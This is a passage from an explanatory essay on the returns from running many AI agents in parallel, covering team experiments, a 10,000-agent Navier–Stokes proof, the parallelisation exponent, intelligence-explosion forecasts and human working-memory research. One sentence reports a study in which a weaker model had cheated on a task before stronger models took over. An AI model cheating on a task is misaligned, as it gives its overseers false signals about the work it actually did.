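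Here, working in parallel more than made up for halving the time available for successive steps. The single agent had almost stopped making progress after six hours, much like the models that reviewed their own finished answers in Gu and colleagues' experiment, so further successive steps helped it little. This is only one task and one model, and a task with longer chains of dependent steps might give the opposite result.

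Wang and colleagues also compared teams of ten with independent agents on 12 tasks, such as speeding up programs for graphics chips and writing computer-checked proofs. Each agent ran for 12 hours, so ten teams of ten used the same number of agent-hours as 100 independent agents. An automatic scorer picked the best result from each group. The teams did better on 10 of the 12 tasks, and the average improvement across all 12 was 27%. The largest gain was on a proof where individual agents mostly failed to make progress. The best score on it rose from 19.0 to 54.8 out of 100.

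### Messages, duplicated work and groupthink

An agent that reads its teammates' messages has less time and context for its own work, and the messages leave out most of what the sender knows. Agents also repeat each other's work. In the teams Kim and colleagues studied, the overlap ranged from 41% with an orchestrator to 50% without one. Some of this repetition is useful as a check, but Kim and colleagues found that the benefit was small compared with the overhead of coordination.

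Agents in a team can also lose time waiting for each other. *SwarmBench* (2026) measured how many subagents different orchestrators kept running at once and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 had the most subagents running at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Starting many subagents saves little time if most of them then wait for the last one to finish. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in teams building web applications, the number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose again in larger teams.

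A manager can make agents wait longer. When Wang and colleagues replaced their teams' shared forum with one agent that assigned all the work, the teams did worse than independent agents at every budget on the three tasks they tested. The workers had to wait for the manager and learned of each other's findings only through it. Kim and colleagues, however, got their best results in finance from teams with an orchestrator. Differences between the tasks probably explain this. A manager can divide a question about a company into parts at the start, but it can't plan for the unexpected discoveries that are most useful to share in an open-ended search.

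Kim and colleagues estimate that errors caused 17.2 times as much extra work among independent agents as in a single agent, but 4.4 times as much when an orchestrator checked the results. However, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. After the researchers accounted for other coordination overhead, the error figures no longer improved predictions of a team's score.

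Checking fails when agents agree too readily. When agents on Wang and colleagues' forum named a teammate, they agreed with that teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed. In one run, six of eight teammates submitted another agent's new best solution as their own within ten minutes. Such copying spreads a good idea quickly, but it also ends the search for a better one. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that leading models also gave in to pressure from others, and that they reached the best overall deal in only 14% of conflicts. On tasks they could solve alone, their success rate fell from 97% to 81% when they took over from a weaker model that had cheated. Models of nearly equal general ability scored up to 11 points apart as teammates, so skill at teamwork doesn't depend only on general ability.

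Groupthink puts large teams at a disadvantage. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it, a single team of 100 scored worse than the best of ten teams of ten, which did 8% to 30% better. On two of them it even scored worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated. Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best of *N* independent results is on average

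*μ* + *σ* × *a*(*N*),

where *a*(*N*) is 0 for one result, about 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. On the machine-learning task, one agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula gives about 82 for the best of 100 agents and 92 for the best of ten teams. One team of 100 counts as a single result, so it gets nothing from the second term and has to rely on a higher mean, which copying holds down.

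Evidence on large teams is still limited. Wang and colleagues ran each team size above ten only one to five times. In the largest teams, the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts, so agents may have missed older discoveries. A better forum might improve large teams' results.

### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used a far larger team of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a motion that starts smoothly can break down. The agents proved that it can by showing that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speeds within a finite time.

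OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, the company set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones and a few easier problems. It divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate with each other, and asked some groups to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents first settled one of the easier problems in about 50 hours by showing that the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction, can break down without any outside force.

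The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach. They moved agents over from the other prize problems, gave them the Euler proof, and switched to a version of the model with more training once it was available. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them to the others. The successful group, of about 10,000 agents, found its proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

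The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem. Axios reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million.

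The 10,000 agents wrote 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million each. That is about a hundred times the longest answer Yang and colleagues allowed in their tests, so the run was deep as well as broad. Agents could use messages to continue each other's work, but since they all worked at the same time, the longest chain of dependent tokens can't have been much longer than what one agent could write in 88 hours. Each agent sent about three messages an hour, or one for every 48,000 tokens it wrote, so it did a lot of reasoning on its own between messages.

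A single agent would need about 100 years to write as much at the same pace. This rough estimate is probably somewhat too high, because many of the agents joined after the start and must have written faster than the average suggests. A single agent might not need all 130 billion tokens, since it wouldn't have to repeat other agents' work or read their messages. It might also get stuck, as Wang and colleagues' agent did after six hours.

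Meanwhile, two mathematicians got related results with far fewer people and a different way of working. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in his spare time, announced solutions to three simpler problems about fluids the night before OpenAI's announcement. Their drafts ran to about 245 pages, and Buckmaster described the project as a month's work for a mathematician and a language model, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. One result was a breakdown of the Euler equations under an outside force. *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, in Science News, calls this result a stepping stone to Navier–Stokes. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard of the pair's progress and adopted their method, and OpenAI denies having seen their work, though its proof follows a similar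 method.

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge went further than OpenAI had. With heavy use of AI, they proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao explained that month. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations, and computers can check both proofs. Breakdown is easier to prove with a force, because the prover can choose it to suit the argument, so the unforced result is stronger.

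Two experts steering an AI system can evidently do work comparable to that of 10,000 agents. However, the comparison is far from controlled. The experts contributed their own ideas and judgement, they took weeks while OpenAI took days, and OpenAI's proof had been public for ten weeks by November.

Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, may be the person best placed to say what the 10,000 agents contributed. In 2025, he had argued for large-scale multi-agent systems in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He said that people today have the same brains as cavemen but have achieved much more because billions of them cooperated and competed over thousands of years. He suggested that AI systems that did the same might also go far beyond what one could do alone. However, the analogy supports depth as much as breadth, because a civilisation's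 discoveries build on each other over a very long time.

In *Noam Brown* (2026), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Brown described multiple agents as a way to avoid waiting years for an answer, but as less efficient than one agent with the whole context. Understanding AI quotes Brown as saying of the Navier–Stokes run, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent", because the main reason for its success was a very powerful model.

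Brown has little professional reason to play down multi-agent work, which makes the remark more credible, but it is a judgement, not a measurement. It is also hard to divide credit between the model and the team, because the result may have needed both. A weaker model might have failed with any number of agents, and one copy of the strong model could not have written 130 billion tokens by that weekend. Brown's remark fits the view that the ability came from the model and the team only made the work faster. Anthropic's tests of teams of up to 100 agents also support this view, while Park and colleagues' results suggest that teams can sometimes do more than add speed.

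Brown also said there was no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hasn't tested this because runs with thousands of agents are so expensive.

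## How fast the returns fall as agents are added

Brown's remark that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as 10,000 was a guess about diminishing returns. Economists who study research describe such returns with the parallelisation exponent, λ (lambda). If *N* workers make progress *N*^λ times as fast as one, then λ = 1 means doubling the workers doubles the speed, and λ = 0 means extra workers add nothing.

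If λ is 0.6, a hundred agents work 100^0.6, or about 16, times as fast as one. A job that takes one agent 100 days takes the team just over six days but uses about 630 agent-days, roughly six times the labour. Ten thousand agents work about 250 times as fast as one and use about 40 times the labour. A team of any size must become about 3.2 times as large to double its speed.

### Stepping on toes

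The exponent comes from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In its simplest form, technology improves each year by a percentage proportional to

*L*^λ / *A*^β,

where *L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level technology has already reached, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter, because two researchers who make the same discovery have added only one discovery to the stock.

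Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, has applied this to AI. According to Understanding AI, he puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms (large teams of agents) that run on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and thinks this closely matches economists' estimates for human teams.

The figures for human researchers are hard to estimate. Over the decades, the number of researchers has grown while ideas have become harder to find. When growth is steady, these two effects cancel, so we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from the historical record. A λ of 1 with a β of 2 fits the same history as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.

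Agents are easier to measure, since one can give the same task to teams of different sizes. If *N* agents finish it *S* times as fast as one agent, then

λ = ln *S* / ln *N*.

The value of λ depends on how many agents one counts. Kimi K2.5 finished broad web searches up to 4.5 times faster when it used subagents, and it can start up to 100 of them. That speedup gives a λ of 0.33 if all 100 were working, but 0.65 if only ten were.

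Ord estimates that 100 agents would work 10 to 25 times as fast as one, and 10,000 agents 100 to 630 times as fast. If that held for the Navier–Stokes run, its 88 hours would equal one to six years of work by a single agent, provided the agent didn't get stuck. One agent would take about a century to write as many tokens, so on this estimate most of the tokens went into duplicated work and coordination.

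Nobody knows whether the range holds at that size. Patel calculated that a person would need about 4,000 years of working weeks to think through 130 billion tokens, and was surprised that the penalty for working in parallel wasn't larger. Brown replied that there isn't yet very good science on teams of this scale. The token count can't settle the question either, because it includes work that agents duplicated.

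### What 10, 30 and 100 agents achieved

Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5.5 alone and in teams of 10, 30 and 100. Understanding AI reports that most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten, and larger teams added much less. After two hours, the team of 100 was far ahead, but the teams of 10 and 30 caught up when they had more time.

That is roughly what one would expect if extra agents only saved time. With a λ of 0.6, 30 agents need about four hours to get as far as 100 agents do in two, and ten agents need about eight. The ten agents use 80 agent-hours instead of 200, so anyone who can wait the extra six hours has little reason to run the other 90.

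However, a pure gain in speed doesn't explain why the smaller teams caught up. The 100 agents could also keep working, and they would have stayed ahead if their results had kept improving at the same rate, so their progress must have slowed. Perhaps they approached the highest score the test allows, or the limit of what this model can do. In the first case, a harder test might still separate the teams, but in the second, more agents wouldn't help on a harder test either.

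Using λ also assumes that one agent could do everything a team can, given enough time. The machine-learning task in Wang and colleagues' study is a counterexample, because two agents did better in six hours than one did in 12, which would require a λ above 1. When a single agent stalls like that, adding a second lets the system achieve more as well as work faster, and no single exponent describes both effects.

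### Naam's ladder of returns

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that adding agents increases speed a lot but intelligence only a little, meaning the ability to solve harder problems. Naam ranks the possible returns from those where doubling the input more than doubles the output down to those that shrink to almost nothing.

Small differences between the rungs become very large as teams grow. In every row of the table, the gain from one agent to ten is set to 1, as in Naam's charts. The other figures are calculated from the formulas, using an exponent of 0.6 for the power law and assuming, for the last row, that each tenfold increase in agents adds half as much as the one before.

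| Type of return | Gain from 1 to 100 agents | Gain from 1 to a billion agents |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: twice the agents, twice the output | 11 | 111 million |
| Power law: output grows as *N*^0.6 | 5 | 84,000 |
| Logarithmic: each tenfold increase adds the same amount | 2 | 9 |
| Sub-logarithmic: each tenfold increase adds less than the last | 1.5 | just under 2 |

Power laws vary widely in how fast returns fall. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input, as Naam points out, but it takes 32 times with 0.2 and 1,024 times with 0.1. Naam concludes that the clearest evidence on larger teams points to the two lowest rungs. Anthropic's results fit the lowest one, since going from 10 agents to 100 added much less than going from one to 10.

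If that pattern continued, a billion copies of a current model would solve few problems that a hundred couldn't. Naam especially doubts that they would make conceptual breakthroughs. Parallel agents can help search through many settings of a known method, but Naam considers them much less useful for finding a new one. Naam grants that the data are thin and that the returns may change.

Part of the contrast arises because λ describes how fast a team progresses, whereas most experiments report a score after a fixed time, and even a single agent's score usually rises slowly with time. Suppose a single agent gains 5 points each time it is given ten times as long. With a λ of 0.6, ten times as many agents are worth about four times as much time, so they add 3 points, and another tenfold increase adds 3 more. The score then grows logarithmically with the number of agents, even though the team's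 speed still follows a power law.

Ord's estimate is therefore compatible with logarithmic scores but harder to reconcile with sub-logarithmic ones, which imply that λ falls as teams grow, that the score is close to its maximum, or that even a single agent would gain less and less from extra time. The last possibility is the most interesting for whether breadth makes a system more capable, because it means the system needs something other than breadth or a longer run.

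### What forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume

Returns to parallel agents matter most for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which then make the software even more efficient.

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth set out the best-known version in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They compare how fast AI software improves with how fast the research effort behind it has to grow, and find that the software probably improves faster. If so, the loop can overcome diminishing returns and speed up, even with a fixed stock of chips. In their illustrative model, as Naam notes, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, which amounts to a λ of 1.

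Alan Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, go further in a 2026 paper. They assume that, at a given level of software, doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That corresponds to a λ of about 1.4, so a hundred researchers would make progress about 570 times as fast as one. With Ord's range of λ for agents, a hundred would make progress 10 to 25 times as fast as one.

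The gap looks decisive, but it matters less to the basic argument than one might think. In Jones's model, let *A* be the efficiency of the software and let the number of AI researchers grow in proportion to it. The growth rate is then proportional to

*A*^λ / *A*^β = *A*^(λ − β),

which rises over time whenever λ is greater than β. Suppose software has improved 1.5 times as fast as research effort has grown, so that λ/β is 1.5. If λ is 1, β must be about 0.67, and if λ is 0.6, β must be 0.4. Growth accelerates in both cases, though more slowly in the second. A low λ doesn't rule out an explosion, because it also changes what the historical record implies about how quickly ideas get harder to find.

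The argument fails if returns are only logarithmic. As the software improves, the logarithm of the number of researchers grows more slowly than any power of *A*, so the growing difficulty of new ideas eventually outweighs the gain from adding researchers. This is why Naam's assumption about how fast returns fall matters so much. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam also disputes the strength of the whole loop, and estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

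In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, the head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, objects that the standard models put no limit on how many researchers can be useful at once. With a λ of 0.6, for example, the power law gives the absurd result that a billion researchers would do a year of one researcher's work in about two minutes.

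Trammell's example is a robot factory whose engineers want to produce robots faster or more cheaply. Productivity won't double in ten minutes, however many engineers join the team. Someone has to find an improvement, implement it and test it, and it will probably take several such rounds before production speeds up at all. An accurate enough simulator of the factory would let the engineers run tests in parallel, but then the extra engineers would be useful because of the simulator.

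Trammell calls such tools *parallelisation technology*. The level of this technology limits how much research effort can be useful at any moment. If that limit rises at least as fast as the number of effective researchers, the usual forecast holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but later. If it rises more slowly still, automation may lead to faster growth without an explosion.

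History is little help in choosing between these cases. Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing their work did, so the ceiling rarely mattered. A model fitted to that period could predict growth well and still fail once AI researchers become plentiful.

### Whether training can raise λ

Current values of λ may reflect how developers have trained agents more than the work itself. Earlier reasoning models were trained to reason alone, and according to Understanding AI, Brown said that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models among other agents, gives them messaging tools, and encourages them to pursue goals together. Brown called this cooperation very difficult to train, so there may be a lot of room for improvement.

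AI agents also have advantages that no human team has. Trammell observes that new copies can start with the same weights and information, and can share code and records of experiments without years of education. Trammell therefore expects that replacing human researchers with AI could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together productively.

Identical copies of an agent tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Trammell thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but today's AI teams are much less varied than human ones. Better communication can stop agents from repeating each other's experiments, but it doesn't give a team an idea that none of its members is likely to have.

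Agents need hardly any special training to cooperate on some tasks. Doubleword's *Agent swarm*, a developer guide, describes a reading job in which each file goes to exactly one worker and workers return only their results. The whole swarm used 2.3 times as many tokens as reading the material once. The method works with any model that can use tools. Training for cooperation should therefore matter most on work that can't be divided this neatly in advance.

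Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more pessimistic and predicts that AI research will suffer more loss and repetition as developers add compute and agents. If output grows as the number of agents raised to the power λ, any constant λ below 1 means that each agent contributes less as the team grows. Training that raised λ from 0.6 to 0.8 would cut the labour that 10,000 agents need per unit of output from about 40 times what one agent needs to about six times, which could decide whether a very large team is affordable.

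Trammell proposes an experiment that could measure such an improvement. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and compare their progress over a fixed period. They could then see at what group size additional agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. Keeping the period fixed helps distinguish the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem.

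### AI research has to wait for its experiments

Even if Naam is right that a swarm mainly saves time, saving time in AI research could bring better models sooner. *Understanding AI* points out that agents running experiments on how to improve AI don't become more intelligent themselves, but the next model may. It also suggests that research swarms may do better than Ord's range, because Park and colleagues found that teams help most on long tasks where agents can check their progress along the way.

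AI research fits that description only in part. Agents can quickly check whether a change makes a small model train faster, but they may not find out whether it also helps a very large model until someone has trained one. That check takes as long as the training run, and all the agents that need the result have to wait.

Experiments have what Trammell calls serial depth. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but many steps within each experiment depend on earlier steps, and shortening that sequence takes something like faster chips. Experiments also often run one after another, because researchers use the results of one to design the next.

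In a hypothetical 30-week project, five training runs take two weeks each, with each run designed using the results of the last. Thinking, programming and analysis take the other 20 weeks. With a λ of 0.6, a hundred agents cut those 20 weeks to about nine days, but the project still takes more than 11 weeks, a speedup of 2.7. Raising λ to 0.9 increases the speedup to 2.9. Amdahl's law applies here too, so no number of agents can raise the speedup above 3, because the training runs must be done in order.

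The laboratory could try to avoid the wait by running every possible next experiment before it knows the result of the first. If there are ten designs to choose from in each round, covering two rounds at once takes 100 combinations, and covering all five takes 100,000. Breadth can therefore replace serial depth here, but the number of combinations grows tenfold with each round. Trammell gives an extreme example in which each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model is a single bit. Even then, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store, let alone test.

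According to OpenAI figures reported by Naam, the company's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, but each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If tokens measured labour and experiments measured progress, the exponent would be about 0.1, far below Ord's range.

But that would be a poor estimate of λ. Agents also use tokens to write code and analyse results, and they may help researchers choose better experiments rather than run more of them. Experiments also need chips, so if the chips available to each researcher have grown only a little, the number of experiments can't grow much either, however many agents are ready to design them. In Forethought's report, Davidson and Eth name this as one of two main obstacles to an explosion, alongside the months it can take to train a new generation of models. They expect both to slow progress, but not necessarily to prevent an explosion.

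Measures of overall progress also show smaller gains than the token counts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the company's internal measures don't show that AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It also describes the model as far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers. These findings cover one company's current model, so they don't set a limit on what later models could do.

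Understanding AI reports that Brown doesn't expect large teams of agents to speed up AI research a hundredfold any time soon, but hasn't ruled out a threefold improvement. Two simple calculations illustrate the difference. With a λ of 0.6 and no waiting, a threefold speedup takes about six times as many researchers, and a hundredfold one takes more than 2,000 times as many. With waiting, a threefold speedup is possible only if experiments that must run in order take up less than a third of the present time, and a hundredfold one only if they take up less than 1%.

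Some forecasts of much faster progress depend on more than the number of agents. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to start automating AI research and to make capabilities grow much faster within a year or two. That could soon lead to billions of agents, but Christiano also expects them to think much faster than people and to be better than the best humans at almost everything. Ord, by contrast, said in an interview with Wiblin (2026) that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

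Better judgement can save time that more agents can't. In the 30-week example, researchers who chose their experiments well enough to need three training runs instead of five would save four weeks of waiting, while going from 100 agents to 10,000 would save little more than one week.

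## Weighing more considerations at once

Adding agents gives a system more lines of reasoning. Sotala also expected parallel power to improve a single line of reasoning by letting a mind consider more before deciding, much as a larger working memory would. The human brain is both highly parallel and intelligent, which seems to support this, but its parallel thinking is mostly quick and automatic, while deliberate reasoning looks much more serial.

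### The 100-step rule

Bostrom's point that a quick judgement leaves time for only about a hundred sequential steps goes back to 1982, when the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard argued that the brain must work in parallel because neurons are so slow. In *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, Feldman (1986) called this limit the 100-step rule and concluded that the brain can't work like a conventional computer, which fetches stored items and processes them in turn. A computer that worked this way with parts as slow as neurons would take far too long.

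Rumelhart, in *The Architecture of Mind*, connected the rule to weighing considerations. Understanding a sentence means finding the reading that best fits many clues that affect each other. That is hard to do one clue at a time, but a network can do it in few steps because each unit adds up all its inputs at once. In some parts of the brain, a neuron has as many as 100,000 inputs.

Even the brain's breadth has limits. Feldman points out that each eye sends about a million fibres to the brain. If the brain had a separate neuron to check for a line between each pair of points on the retina, it would need about a trillion neurons, ten times as many as it has.

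The rule covers only quick judgements, so it leaves open how much of slower, deliberate thinking is parallel.

### Decisions that wait in line

Psychologists test whether people can make two decisions at once by giving them two simple tasks in quick succession. A person might press a key to show whether a tone is high or low, and name a letter on a screen. When the letter appears well after the tone, both answers are quick. As the gap shrinks, the second answer takes longer, until each millisecond cut from the gap adds almost a millisecond to that answer's response time.

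Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, attributes this delay to a central bottleneck. People can perceive one signal while they deal with another, but they choose their responses one at a time. Suppose each task takes 100 milliseconds to perceive the signal, 200 to choose a response and 100 to carry it out, and the second signal comes 50 milliseconds after the first. The person has perceived the second signal by 150 milliseconds, but can't start the second choice until the first is finished at 300. The second response is therefore complete 550 milliseconds after its signal, instead of 400. If the second signal is faint and takes another 50 milliseconds to perceive, the response comes no later, because the person would have spent that time waiting anyway.

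Experiments reviewed by Pashler fit this pattern:

- Making the second signal fainter slowed the second answer less when the two tasks overlapped.
- An arbitrary rule about which key went with which shape slowed the second answer by about 60 milliseconds, whatever the gap. This is what one would expect if choosing a response has to wait its turn.
- When the first response was three key presses instead of one, it took 489 milliseconds longer to complete, but the second answer came only 64 milliseconds later. The queue is therefore mainly for choosing a response, not for carrying it out.

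Retrieving a word from memory and mentally rotating a shape also had to wait. Both are closer to reasoning than pressing a key is.

Mittelstädt, Mackenzie and Miller dispute that the queue is strict. In *Evidence of Resource Sharing in the Psychological Refractory Period (PRP) Paradigm*, they argue that people can work on two tasks at once, but more slowly, because the tasks share limited resources. If they are right, people still gain little from working in parallel, because two tasks that each run at half speed take as long together as they would one after the other. The dispute therefore has limited bearing on Sotala's argument. Pashler's conclusions are also limited to tasks that people have practised a modest amount.

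### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, although the senses take in about a billion. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

A skilled typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit, so the rate is 10 bits per second. To separate thinking from finger speed, Zheng and Meister also look at people who memorise a scrambled Rubik's cube and solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and one record holder memorised it in about 5.5 seconds, which is 12 bits per second. Another champion memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or 18 bits per second.

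Ten bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since Zheng and Meister's figures for reading run from 28 to 45. Other methods give lower numbers. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain a signal was and how long people saw it, and estimated a capacity of 3 to 4 bits per second. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called Zheng and Meister's findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but noted that unconscious ones such as walking might have much higher rates.

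However, a low rate is weak evidence that thinking is serial, because the rate doesn't measure how much processing goes into a decision. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it counts only information that changes the outcome of the task. A chess player who chooses among 32 legal moves produces at most 5 bits, and so does a computer that compares a billion positions in parallel before making the same choice.

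Zheng and Meister cite research showing that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although a player who could follow many lines of play at once would have a powerful advantage. A shortage of neurons doesn't seem to explain this limit, since one realistic simulation of a simple decision used only 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. Zheng and Meister suggest that the limit may date back to early animals, whose brains had to steer one body towards one piece of food.

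So a mind can have a great deal of parallel hardware and still follow only one train of thought. That weakens Sotala's inference from the brain, because adding more hardware of the same kind might not let a mind follow more than one. But if the limit is an accident of evolution, a digital mind doesn't have to share it. Chess programs, for example, already examine many lines of play in parallel.

### Working memory and reasoning

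People can hold only about four items in working memory, although one item can be a familiar group, such as the digits of a well-known date. Bostrom suggests, in a passage AI Impacts has online, that a mind with a larger working memory might intuitively grasp complex relationships that people must work through laboriously. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes a disagreement among psychologists about whether the limit is a fixed number of slots or a shared resource that is spread more thinly as items are added.

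Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, argues that working memory capacity limits memory for the links between items, not for the items themselves. In two experiments, people memorised lists of words and then had to recall one word chosen at random. They made more mistakes on longer lists, but the wrong answer was nearly always another word from the same list. They remembered which words they had seen but not where each one belonged. If Oberauer is right, a larger working memory would mainly help a person keep track of how facts relate to each other.

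Working memory is closely related to reasoning. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies of how working memory correlates with intelligence, especially fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. One analysis of 86 samples found an average correlation of 0.48. Analyses that combined several tests to reduce measurement error found 0.72 and 0.85. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the differences between people that the two abilities have in common, from 23% to 72%. Part of the overlap may come from the tests, since some studies used arithmetic to measure both.

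A correlation doesn't establish that a larger working memory makes people reason better. If a larger working memory does have this effect, training that enlarges it should raise intelligence. In a well-known early experiment, people practised the dual n-back task for 8 to 19 days. They followed two streams of signals, usually positions on a screen and spoken letters, and indicated whenever a signal matched the one a certain number of steps earlier in the same stream. Their scores on intelligence tests improved more than those of people who hadn't trained.

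Later experiments mostly failed to repeat this. In one, people who did 20 sessions of the same task got better at it, but their average scores fell on six of eight measures of fluid intelligence. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* found that six weeks of training improved intelligence no more than training in processing speed or no training. *Working Memory Training for Schoolchildren Improves Working Memory* (Żelechowska, Sarzyńska and Nęcka, 2017) studied 69 children aged 8 to 10, whose working memory improved but whose intelligence didn't. In *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?*, training also failed to improve people's reasoning by analogy.

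These results are weaker evidence than they look, because training may not enlarge working memory much. An analysis of 87 studies, summarised by Hagemann and colleagues, found that training improved performance on the practised tasks by about 0.8 standard deviations, on other working-memory tasks by about 0.3, and on tests more closely related to intelligence by less than 0.1. Even if the whole correlation between working memory and reasoning were causal, an improvement of 0.3 in working memory should raise reasoning by only about 0.15 to 0.25. The studies therefore count against a strong effect, but they can't rule out a moderate one.

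Hagemann and colleagues tried the opposite approach and occupied part of people's working memory. Sixty people solved puzzles by finding the missing piece of a pattern while also doing one of four secondary tasks. Loading the part of working memory that controls attention lowered their scores and explained 15% of the variation in them. In a second experiment, the same secondary tasks explained 40% of the variation in scores on working-memory tests. Working memory evidently affects reasoning, but other things must matter too. Also, taking away capacity that a mind relies on may hurt more than adding the same amount would help.

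In *Intelligence test items varying in capacity demands*, Frischkorn and Oberauer (2021) simulated three theories in which working memory capacity limits reasoning. They found that even under these theories, working memory need not matter more on puzzles that require people to keep more in mind; almost any pattern could result. Experiments that test whether it does therefore can't settle whether capacity limits reasoning.

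### Attention as parallel consideration

Developers have greatly increased how much a language model can take in at once, while nobody has found a way to increase a person's working memory tenfold. GPT-3, released in 2020, could read about 2,000 tokens at a time. Some models released since 2024 can read a million or more.

Attention makes use of all this text in parallel. For each token, the model gives every token it can see (in most language models, the token itself and all earlier ones) a score for how relevant it is. If the scores are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, token *i* gets the weight

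*e*^(*s*ᵢ) / (*e*^(*s*₁) + *e*^(*s*₂) + …).

The weights add up to 1, and the model uses them to average the information from all those tokens. The hardware can calculate all the scores at once, so considering 100,000 tokens takes hardly more dependent steps than considering ten. This is the closest existing thing to the advantage Sotala described.

The formula also shows why a longer text can make it harder to use any one fact. Suppose the one relevant token scores 5 points higher than each of the others. Among 1,000 irrelevant tokens it gets 13% of the weight, but among 100,000 it gets only 0.15%. To get half the weight, it would need a lead of about 6.9 points in the shorter text and 11.5 in the longer one. Models can learn to produce larger leads, but a longer text requires them to separate relevant from irrelevant text more sharply. Similarly, Sotala later suggested that people with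 a good working memory may have it because they filter better, not because they store more.

### Ten separate reports and ten linked ones

The benefit of considering more facts at once depends on how the facts are related. Suppose ten scouts each tell a commander whether the enemy has left. Each scout is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A commander who can consider only four reports, and tosses a coin to break ties, makes the right decision 78% of the time. With all ten reports, this rises to 90%.

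Here breadth improves a single decision rather than just allowing more attempts at it. It also replaces serial depth, since processors can add up ten reports in pairs in four rounds. A commander with a poor memory could still reach the same 90% by hearing the scouts one by one and keeping a running tally, but it would take longer. So for independent facts, a large working memory mainly saves time.

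Now suppose the ten reports are in code, and each contains the key to the next. Only the tenth reveals whether the enemy has left. Having all ten on the table at once doesn't help the commander, because each has to be read before the next. If each key is a six-digit number, an enormous staff could try every possible key on every message in parallel and then trace the correct keys through the results. But that would take about nine million decodings instead of ten, or about nine trillion with twelve-digit keys.

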